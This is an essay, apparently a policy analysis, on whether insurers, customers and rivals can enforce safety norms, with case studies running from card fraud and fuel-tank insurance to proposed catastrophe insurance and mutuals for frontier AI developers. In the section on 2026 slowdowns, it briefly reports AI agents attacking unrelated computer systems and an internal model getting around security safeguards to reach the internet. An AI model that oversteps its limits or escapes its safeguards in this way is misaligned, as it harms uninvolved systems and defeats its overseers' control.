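Many companies that must follow the card-security standard don't stay compliant, despite the threat of fines and exclusion. Verizon, which audits companies against the standard, reported that 11 per cent of those it assessed in 2012 were fully compliant between annual audits. The share rose to 55 per cent in 2016, fell to 28 per cent in 2019 and recovered to 43 per cent in 2020. These companies are not a random sample, and one that misses a single requirement out of several hundred counts as non-compliant. The standard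 also became more demanding over the period.

Verizon also said that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. If 40 per cent of companies were compliant and compliance made no difference, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant is about 0.6 per cent. The evidence for the standard is weaker than this figure suggests, because investigators search a breached company for the weakness that let the thieves in, while auditors only sample the systems of a company that seems secure. Many companies that passed an audit might therefore have failed an investigation.

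Counterfeit cards provide a clearer success. In October 2015 the networks moved the cost of counterfeiting to whichever side had not adopted chips. By March 2019 counterfeit fraud at American shops with chip readers had fallen by 87 per cent, according to Visa. The chip did the technical work, but chips were not new, and British shops had mostly switched about ten years earlier. The new rule gave American banks and shops a reason to pay for them. (The theft of Target's card data in 2013 had also embarrassed the industry into moving faster.)

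Some of the thieves probably switched to remote fraud. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on cards used remotely, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the rule didn't cause all of the increase in remote fraud, but the fall in counterfeiting overstates what customers and banks gained.

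### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks provide much better evidence, because neighbouring American states insured the same risk in different ways. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners, mostly petrol stations, to show they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a public fund to cover the cost. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether it was new fibreglass or old bare steel, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest.

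By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks more likely to leak.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states before and after the change. The table gives the average number of leaks per year per 100 facilities, including those that had closed.

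| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. That comes to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, avoiding those leaks saved Michigan about $400 million.

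Insurers' prices gave owners a good reason to replace old tanks. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 on that year's premium, but would have saved nothing under a public fund.

Stations that stayed open throughout the period accounted for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. About the same share of stations closed in both states, but Michigan's owners shut the leakiest ones sooner, which accounted for the other half.

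Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down. Owners risked a federal penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and state inspectors checked the ground when an owner removed a tank. Buyers usually tested a site too, so a hidden leak could make it unsellable.

Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and the December 1998 federal deadline for upgrading old tanks might have helped it more than Illinois. But the gap between the two states had already narrowed in 1996, soon after Michigan's owners began buying private insurance.

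A harder problem is that only one state, Michigan, changed its system. The study's margins of error allow for mistakes in classifying leaks, but not for another event that affected only Michigan. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the test in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

The study also compares two kinds of insurance, and not insurance with no insurance. It shows that pricing by risk probably works better than charging everyone the same. It can't show that the stations leaked less than they would have if their owners had paid for every leak themselves. Many could not have paid, however, and that weakens the alternatives. Small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt, and firms often ignore rules that require safer equipment, according to Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*

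Results from other kinds of insurance are mixed. Trout cites American research on drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once monitored. But he also cites strong evidence that car insurance makes some drivers less careful, and studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution increased the harm or reduced it only slightly.

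### Cyber insurers and the missing monitors

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use claims data to learn which security measures worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers did little to make their customers more secure, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

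Insurers had trouble finding out how often attacks happened. A California law passed in 2002 required companies to report stolen personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

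Insurers couldn't easily tell careful customers from careless ones either. Most relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often got no discount. Brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep the checks light, and an insurer that insisted on thorough inspections could lose business to one that didn't.

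In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain why cyber insurers learned little about prevention from paying claims. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, so insurers lost some of the evidence they needed to decide which safeguards to require.

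Trout thinks cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. He also points out that they price the risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the costly NotPetya attack, they paid out only about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums. But an insurer can improve that figure by charging more or covering less, even if its customers suffer just as many attacks. The figure therefore doesn't show whether customers became safer, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff care about.

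The two sides also disagree about why claims surged. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, while Schwarcz and Wolff blame insurers' inability to predict what attackers would do. The pandemic surely made the surge worse, but it can't have started it, because the surge began in 2019.

Insurers that cover company directors against lawsuits did even less. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that business for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006). They found that insurers neither monitored the public companies they covered nor offered them programmes to prevent losses. Trout lists this case among the failures. One likely reason is that managers choose the insurance, and few would choose an insurer that wanted to supervise them, even if shareholders might have welcomed the supervision.

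### Does the kind of risk explain the difference?

Trout accepts that insurers failed in some of these cases, but argues that the failures follow a pattern. He expects insurers to improve safety most when they are specialists or mutuals with few competitors and insure large customers against rare disasters. He expects the least improvement when the risk changes quickly, when criminals cause the harm deliberately, or when a good legal defense costs less than safety measures.

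| Case | Reasons to expect success | Reasons to expect failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Rare disasters, specialist insurers, little competition | Few accidents to learn from | Much safer, but the cause is uncertain |
| Fuel tanks | Owners often unable to pay for a leak | Small customers, several competing insurers | Leaks fell by an extra 23 per cent of the original rate |
| Cyber insurance | Some very large policies | Deliberate attacks, changing technology, strong competition | Little improvement for many years |
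| Directors' liability | Large customers and large claims | Competition, and legal defence as a substitute for prevention | No monitoring |

Trout's account fits nuclear power and cyber insurance well, but it fits fuel tanks less well. He groups tank leaks with catastrophic pollution, but a $125,000 clean-up is catastrophic only for the station's owner. For an insurer, it is a routine claim from a small customer, which on his account should attract little effort.

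Michigan's insurers succeeded with little effort because they could judge a tank by its age and materials, which an owner couldn't easily misstate, without monitoring anyone's behavior. Cyber insurers would have had to check thousands of settings that could change the next day. How easily an insurer can check a precaution seems to explain the difference in their results better than the size of the disaster or the number of insurers does.

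Directors' insurance is also a problem for Trout's framework because the customers are large and the claims can be very expensive, so insurers should have found monitoring worthwhile. He can answer that competition and clever lawyers outweighed those advantages. That may be true, but with so many factors and so few cases, he could explain almost any result after the fact. He also built the framework partly from these same examples, so correctly predicting a new one would be stronger evidence for it.

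Frontier AI has features from both ends of the table. A few large developers could cause rare disasters, as in nuclear power, but their technology changes quickly and criminals can misuse it, as in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to repeat their cyber failures, except with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and could become common enough to study. Trout answers that insurers can at least attack an AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a reactor. His framework doesn't rank these features by importance.

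### What four successes can show

The four industries were chosen because they appeared to succeed, so they can't show that the four conditions are sufficient. Another industry may have met all four and still had just as many accidents.

Successes are more useful for testing whether a condition is necessary, because a single success without it proves that it isn't. Michigan's tank owners could choose among several competing insurers, yet leaks fell. If the study is right, a concentrated insurance market isn't necessary when the law requires insurance and insurers can cheaply check the risk. The card networks reduced counterfeiting while bearing little of the fraud losses themselves, so shared exposure to loss isn't always necessary either.

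Finding a condition in all four industries is only weak evidence that the condition is necessary. If 80 per cent of successful arrangements had concentrated buyers or insurers, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that four picked at random would all have them. Four cases are therefore too few to tell a necessary condition from a common one. These four were also not picked at random, and the conditions were drawn from them, so a rough fit is to be expected.

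Similar reasoning applies to mutuals. Trout notes that nearly all the prominent examples of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals. But the hull clubs that insured the poorly maintained ships that Lloyd's refused were also mutuals, and they are seldom cited as successes.

Failed schemes would be better evidence of which conditions matter if each had lacked only one. The American chemical industry's voluntary safety code, for example, began without sanctions or outside checks, and its members improved no faster than other firms, but its failure can't show which omission mattered. Cyber insurance similarly had trouble with both competition and verification.

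The nine states that closed their tank funds after Michigan, between 1996 and 2007, would make a fairer test because a researcher could include all of them without knowing in advance where leaks had fallen. Insurers probably competed harder in some states than in others, and inspectors visited some stations more often. Comparing these differences with changes in leaks would show whether competition or inspection mattered more, at least for fuel tanks.

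## How competition between AI developers affects enforcement

Michigan's petrol stations were competing for drivers when insurers pushed them to replace old tanks, and leaks still fell. A station that closed for a week to dig up a tank lost a week's sales, but most of its customers presumably came back. An AI developer that holds back a model for two months may lose its customers to a rival, so a safety step that takes time can cost far more in lost sales than the work itself costs.

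### What a delay costs

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $100 million and delays its next model by two months. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) If the nearest rival is a year behind, most customers wait, and the developer loses little beyond the $100 million. If a rival is about to release something better than the developer's current model, a tenth of the developer's customers might leave, cutting its profit by $400 million a year. Complying would then cost $500 million in the first year, so the penalty for breaking the norm would have to be about five times as large as in the first case to make the developer run the test.

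Close competition between AI developers should make it easier for customers to enforce a safety norm, but it also makes it easier for them to switch to a better or cheaper model. When two models are almost equally good, a bank loses little by dropping one over safety, so its threat to leave is credible. But the bank has more reason to switch for quality or price. If it waited for a fully tested model, it would have to use an older one while its competitors moved ahead, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

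Investors and suppliers have their own reasons to want developers to move quickly. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing power it has ordered. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times what it spent on running models for customers. Delaying a model does not reduce most of these bills. The cloud companies that supply the computing power also own shares in Anthropic, so they benefit from its rapid growth both as suppliers and as shareholders.

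Auditors and insurers might relax their terms because they have so few frontier developers to work for. An auditor with six clients of equal size loses a sixth of its income if one leaves after failing an audit, compared with 0.1 per cent for an auditor with a thousand. Research on other certifiers suggests that competition between them makes them more lenient. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as the agency Fitch took business from its two larger rivals, the rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that garages testing car emissions in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, and that drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time.

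In both industries, the party being examined chose its examiner. If insurers or customers chose the auditor instead, competition could raise standards, because auditors would win work by finding faults. There is little sign yet that AI insurers or auditors are lowering their standards to win a frontier developer's business. Most insurers are still trying to avoid the risk, and independent evaluation of these companies is too new to have much of a market.

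### How close the rivals are

The lead can change hands within days. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI (Epoch AI, November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represented roughly four months of progress. By November 17 OpenAI had a model that roughly tied it, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

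Surveys suggest that few companies change AI supplier in a given year, although many use several models and are already set up to switch. In a 2025 survey of 100 large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. But the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* from Menlo Ventures, another investment firm, reported that only 11 per cent of the companies surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A developer that is a few weeks late with a new model may therefore keep most of its existing customers and lose mainly new ones. Both firms invest in AI developers, and both surveys are more than a year old.

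Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

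### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Two leading developers have safety policies that take their competitors' actions into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it deals with dangerous capabilities. The revised framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

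In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

A conditional promise may be more honest than an absolute one that a company would break under pressure, but it is harder for a counterparty to enforce. An insurer that made cover depend on OpenAI following its own framework would also have to judge rivals' safeguards, and one careless developer could loosen the requirements on a careful one.

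### Trout's account of the distortions

Trout argues that competition gives AI developers several reasons to take too little care, even where the law would make them pay for an accident. The most obvious is the race for market share. In 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, presumably because they expected the winners to dominate an enormous market. The companies' leaders also describe advanced AI as decisive for humanity's future, so they may want to be first for reasons other than profit.

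Trout thinks the race discourages only some safety work. Developers spend heavily on stopping their models from inventing facts because success would win customers, but preventing a disaster that might never happen wins few contracts. He points to press reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence fits his account but doesn't establish that competition is the cause, since a company with no rivals can also neglect the risk of rare disasters.

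Start-ups have another reason to hurry, because one that falls behind may lose its investors long before anyone sues it. That pressure has eased for Anthropic since Trout wrote. It raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Trout does not expect insurers to remove the advantage of being first. If an insurer charged each developer a premium that exactly matched its risk, the developer would still face the same choice between speed and the cost of accidents. An insurer could do more by requiring certain precautions of every developer it covers, because it doesn't care which of them is first. Trout expects even this to set only a minimum standard. His argument works best for an insurer that covers most of the leading developers, since a developer in a hurry could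 otherwise choose a more lenient insurer.

Trout is more hopeful about safety research that rivals can copy. Suppose a $100 million research programme would save developers $10 for every customer they have. A single developer with 20 million customers would save $200 million, so it would pay for the programme. If five developers had 4 million customers each, the programme would save each of them only $40 million, and each would prefer to copy the others' results. An insurer that covered all five could collect more of the benefit through lower claims. It would probably fund better ways to test and control existing models, but Trout doubts that it would pay for entirely new kinds of AI that its customers don't yet sell.

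He thinks insurers could also reduce overconfidence. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the object was worth, and the developer willing to move fastest may similarly be the one that most underestimates the danger. Experience corrects such mistakes only when accidents are common. Large insurers have dealt with rare disasters in other industries and dislike risks they can't estimate. But an overconfident founder is also likely to buy too little insurance.

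Even if every developer meant well, one might release a dangerous model by mistake. If five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would release such a model would be about 41 per cent. Trout suggests that developers need a way to share information and police each other, as nuclear operators do.

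### Ships, shops and aircraft

A short delay in nuclear power or tanker shipping does not normally give a rival a lasting lead. A nuclear operator that keeps a reactor shut for two extra months might lose $50 million in electricity sales, but it can sell electricity as usual once the reactor restarts. A tanker owner that misses a cargo because of repairs can compete for the next one.

Shipping and retail are also fiercely competitive, so competition itself can't be what sets AI apart. Shipowners compete mainly on price, and an owner who neglects maintenance can undercut one who doesn't. Trout cites research that found less safe products or more injuries at firms with low profit margins, including airlines. Tanker vetting still works to some extent because the same buyers inspect both kinds of owner, and saving on maintenance does an owner little good if he loses the charter because of it.

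Shops sometimes care about timing too. Some American retailers left their new chip readers switched off over Christmas 2015 because chip payments were slower and they feared long queues. But they were protecting only a few weeks of sales and could turn the readers on in January.

Aircraft manufacturing offers a closer comparison, since airlines that choose one maker's aircraft may stay with it for decades. In 2011 Boeing risked losing a large order from American Airlines to Airbus, which was developing a more efficient aircraft. Boeing decided to update its 737 instead of taking longer to design a replacement. It then promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required pilots to train for the new version in a simulator. The contract gave Boeing a strong financial reason to argue that pilots didn't need the training. The new version, called the 737 MAX,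 crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes.

Boeing had large, expert customers and plenty of liability insurance. One major customer used its bargaining power to avoid an expense, much as a large AI customer might demand access to a model before testers have finished evaluating it.

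### When competition spreads a safeguard

Competition can also spread a practice through an industry quickly. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to pay if its business customers lost copyright cases over what its AI tools produced. Adobe had made a similar promise in June, and Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that these indemnities became a competitive requirement. (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, where Trout works.)

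Trout and colleagues say indemnities spread rapidly because they are a believable sign of quality and make a product easier to sell. Smaller vendors that couldn't make a believable promise by themselves bought insurance, and their insurers required them to adopt safeguards. Microsoft's indemnity covered only customers who kept its built-in content filters on.

Copyright indemnities were an easy norm for competing AI developers to adopt. An indemnity protected the customer, who could check for it by reading the contract. It delayed no product, and a rich company could afford it. A test for catastrophic risk mainly protects people other than the customer, takes time, and is hard for the customer to judge. The indemnities therefore show that AI vendors will match a rival's terms when buyers care, but they are weak evidence of whether buyers would care about a slower and less visible precaution.

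Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can also spread those precautions, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits had done this, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

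Skilled researchers are scarce, so they may have more leverage over a developer than a typical customer does. They can also see what happens inside the company. But Amodei offers no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. He also hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's published safety research, while Trout expects such copying to discourage developers from paying for research. Both could be right if publishing helps a developer's recruiting and reputation enough to make up for what it gives away.

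### The calls to slow down in 2026

In a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The number of signatories rose to 1,171 after the statement was first reported on July 28 (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They did not threaten to stop work if their employers refused to slow down.

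In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within hours, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

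Two developers have since gone beyond agreeing with an essay and delayed training their models. OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November until at least January, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

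Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay may hold back more progress now than a year ago, since METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it was then, according to ABC News.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, despite its decision to wait. This counts against the view that investors always want speed, but one day's trading is weak evidence. Some buyers may have been betting on rumours from the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. Others may have thought that a safer company would have less trouble with regulators.

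Critics suspect that the leading developers are protecting their position. Trent argues that slower development at the frontier protects the companies already there from new competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules. Karpf also points out, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

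The delays are evidence that a leading developer can lose some weeks and remain competitive, which makes it harder for one to argue that rivals leave it no time for a particular safety test. They don't show that competition has stopped mattering. OpenAI acted after a security failure, and Anthropic chose a delay short enough to remain among the leading developers. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

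### One norm for all the leading developers

A developer loses less from a delay if its rivals must wait too. The table gives one developer's expected profit, in billions of dollars, when it and a single equal rival each decide whether to delay a model for testing. The figures account for the harm that an accident at either company would do to both.

| | Rival delays | Rival does not delay |
|---|---|---|
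| Developer delays | 9 | 5 |
| Developer does not delay | 11 | 8 |

Without enforcement, each developer earns more by not delaying, whatever the other does. Each therefore earns $8 billion, instead of the $9 billion it would earn if both delayed. A counterparty could change this by threatening a penalty. If a developer expects its rival to delay, an expected loss of just over $2 billion is enough to make it delay too. If it expects its rival to go ahead, the expected loss must exceed $3 billion.

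Imposing a norm on all developers at once therefore makes enforcement easier but not unnecessary. With a penalty of $2.5 billion, each developer would wait only if it trusted the other to wait. Outside checks would matter even more than they do for a single firm, because each developer would want proof that its rivals were complying. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as a way to provide that proof, and compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An insurer or a large customer could impose a different kind of penalty, but only if it did enough business with the developer for the penalty to hurt.

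No single insurer, customer or supplier can enforce safety norms on all the leading developers, least of all on Google, which depends little on outside suppliers. Several insurers or customers might adopt the same standard independently, but developers that agreed among themselves to slow down would risk breaking competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

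Leaders and followers also have reason to prefer different rules about delays. If every developer had to wait two months before each release, the leader would keep its lead, as Trent fears. Anthropic has instead promised to wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on more capable ones. If that were an industry rule, a follower whose models didn't advance the frontier wouldn't have to wait and could catch up.

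Some norms, such as disconnecting security tests from the internet, would hardly affect the race between developers because they would not delay any model for long. Counterparties could enforce these norms even in a close race, but would find it much harder to enforce a norm that required months of testing.

### Developers that counterparties can't reach

Suppose both developers in the table delay, and a third company, which no Western insurer or customer can influence, takes $2 billion of profit from each. Each would then earn $7 billion, less than the $8 billion each would have earned if both had raced, assuming the third company would have won little business from them in that case. They would no longer want the norm and would have good reason to lobby against it.

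A company like Moonshot AI could play that part. Amodei puts American developers no more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases, and Raschka's comparison of public models puts the best Chinese one only three months behind. If all American developers held back new models for three months, customers could download a model about as good as those they already had, but not a much better one unless Moonshot kept improving at the same speed.

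Enforcement that slows the leading AI developers might not cause them to lose ground to followers, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy if new ones came out more slowly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Many businesses also hesitate to rely on open-weight models. Menlo Ventures found in 2025 that companies used them for only 13 per cent of their AI work, down from 19 per cent six months earlier, though open-weight models were further behind the leading models then.

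Delays of a few weeks therefore seem unlikely to drive many customers to developers outside the norm, while delays of six months or more might. Models from those developers could threaten safety before they drew away many customers, because a criminal who wants a model without safeguards doesn't need the best one available, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't need an insurer's approval. Stricter norms for the leading developers would still reduce the danger from the most capable models, but only until others built models with the same abilities, which takes perhaps six or seven months in cybersecurity.

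## Proposals to make private enforcement work for frontier AI

No insurer today covers all the leading AI developers, has a right to inspect them and stands to lose billions if one of them causes a disaster. Lawyers, insurers and policy researchers have proposed ways to create such an insurer or find a substitute. Some of the people making these proposals would benefit if governments adopted them. For example, Trout, who has one of the most detailed plans, works for AIUC, which arranges AI insurance.

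### A narrow insurance mandate

Trout would require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only against named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover disasters that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating and could not be a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google's captive, for example, would have little reason to tell Google to delay a model.

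He thinks a broader requirement would achieve much less. If many developers and users of AI each had to carry about $100 million of cover, and insurers could exclude catastrophes, insurers would compete to sell small policies and learn from the claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

Trout has talked to insurers and expects that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Cyber cover typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He doubts that anyone would sell catastrophe cover much above $500 million. Developers could then form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If they didn't, regulators could push insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover the normal market won't provide. Trout prefers a mutual because it would return any surplus to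 its members and probably spend more on prevention. It could also borrow engineers from the developers. In January 2026, he suggested that developers form a mutual voluntarily, and that the government make cover compulsory only if they failed.

Under the mandate, one insurer would probably cover all the leading developers, so a developer could not threaten to leave for a more lenient insurer. The insurer would have up to $2 billion at stake on each developer and could insist on inspections, but it would still lack a reliable measure of catastrophic risk.

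A mutual would also find it difficult to exclude a developer. If cover were compulsory, a developer that lost it would presumably have to stop work on its most advanced models. Refusing cover would therefore be as drastic as NEIL closing a reactor, and a threat to do so would be as hard to believe. A voluntary mutual could refuse a developer more easily, but the developer could keep working without its cover. American law shields insurers from much of competition law but not from the ban on boycotts, so Trout accepts that a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily.

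### Can insurers price the risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers would struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, as they did in cyber insurance. Trout concedes that this would be hard, but answers that insurers can require precautions even if they cannot price them. Insurers could also base premiums on the size of a developer's business. This would not reward careful testing, but it would make rapid expansion more expensive.

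The effect might be small, because a premium of 10 per cent of a $2 billion coverage limit would be $200 million a year, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at May's rate.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that insurers don't need to know the precise probability of a catastrophe, only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. They insured satellite launches, for example, before satellites had any record of losses. They would charge more for a system they couldn't evaluate, which would give the developer a reason to give evaluators access.

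Trout's case studies suggest where this might fail. Even with little data, insurers have priced dangers reasonably well when they had thought about them, as life insurers did with pandemics. But they were badly wrong about terrorism before September 2001 and about business-interruption claims from the long lockdowns of 2020, because they had hardly considered either. He therefore proposes that AI insurers search systematically for new threats. That should help with dangers that someone can imagine, but Anthropic's own tests gave no warning of its models' break-ins.

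### Whom the victims could sue

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a group of California policy advisers that insurance probably would not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law also made them liable for it.

Trout's earlier plan for compulsory insurance, modelled on nuclear power, would make a developer's liability strict, exclusive and limited for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Suppose an AI agent disables a city's water supply. Strict liability would let the victims claim without proving the developer was careless. Exclusive liability would make the developer the only company they could sue, so insurers would not have to cover several firms for the same accident. A limit would keep the developer's total liability within what insurers could provide.

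These rules would define the insurer's losses but would not help it inspect a developer or refuse to insure one. They could also protect other firms that deserve blame, such as a company that switched off the agent's safeguards. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the developer can generally still recover its costs from whoever was at fault under an exclusive regime.

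Weil would increase some awards instead of limiting them. He wants courts to impose punitive damages after a near miss, so that the developer pays for the catastrophe it risked. If an incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, for instance, the developer might owe $1 billion even if it did little damage. The developer would then pay while it still had money. But courts would have to estimate that chance, which is no easier for them than for insurers.

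### Five developers in a mutual

Trout and colleagues also suggest that frontier developers insure one another against catastrophes. The 37 authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, AIUC and several insurers, though not every author endorses every claim. Some in the insurance industry consider the authors' warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

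The following assumptions, all invented, show how such a mutual might share a loss:

- It has five members.
- One of them causes $20 billion of harm to outsiders.
- Commercial insurers pay the first $500 million.
- All five members, including the one responsible, pay equal retrospective premiums for the rest.
- Each member has a 1 in 200 chance of causing such an accident in any year.

The five members would owe $19.5 billion in total, or $3.9 billion each. If the developer responsible went bankrupt and paid nothing, each of the other four would owe about $4.9 billion. At the revenue rates reported this year, $3.9 billion is about a month's revenue for Anthropic and five weeks' for OpenAI. Either could pay, but paying that much might bankrupt a much smaller developer. If members instead paid in proportion to their revenue, a developer with 40 per cent of the group's revenue would owe $7.8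 billion and one with 2 per cent would owe $390 million.

The prospect of that bill would give the members good reason to pay for inspections. If inspectors halved everyone's risk, the five would together save about $244 million a year, more than three times what METR reported raising in August. But the saving depends on the assumed risk. If each developer's chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000, halving it would save the group only about $5 million a year.

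The bill alone would do less to make a developer careful about its own models. Suppose a $30 million test would halve one developer's risk. A rich developer outside the mutual would bear the whole $20 billion, so the test would be worth $50 million a year to it. A member would bear only $3.9 billion, so the test would be worth about $10 million to it, and it would skip the test. But the test would be worth about $49 million to all five members together, so they would gain by making it a condition of cover. A safety step that cost $500 million in lost sales would not be worth taking even for the group.

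A mutual could therefore make developers take cheap and moderately expensive precautions if it enforced its rules. Trout expects a mutual to be independent because no single member would control its board, but a majority of members still could. In a mutual with five members, three that disliked a rule could outvote the other two.

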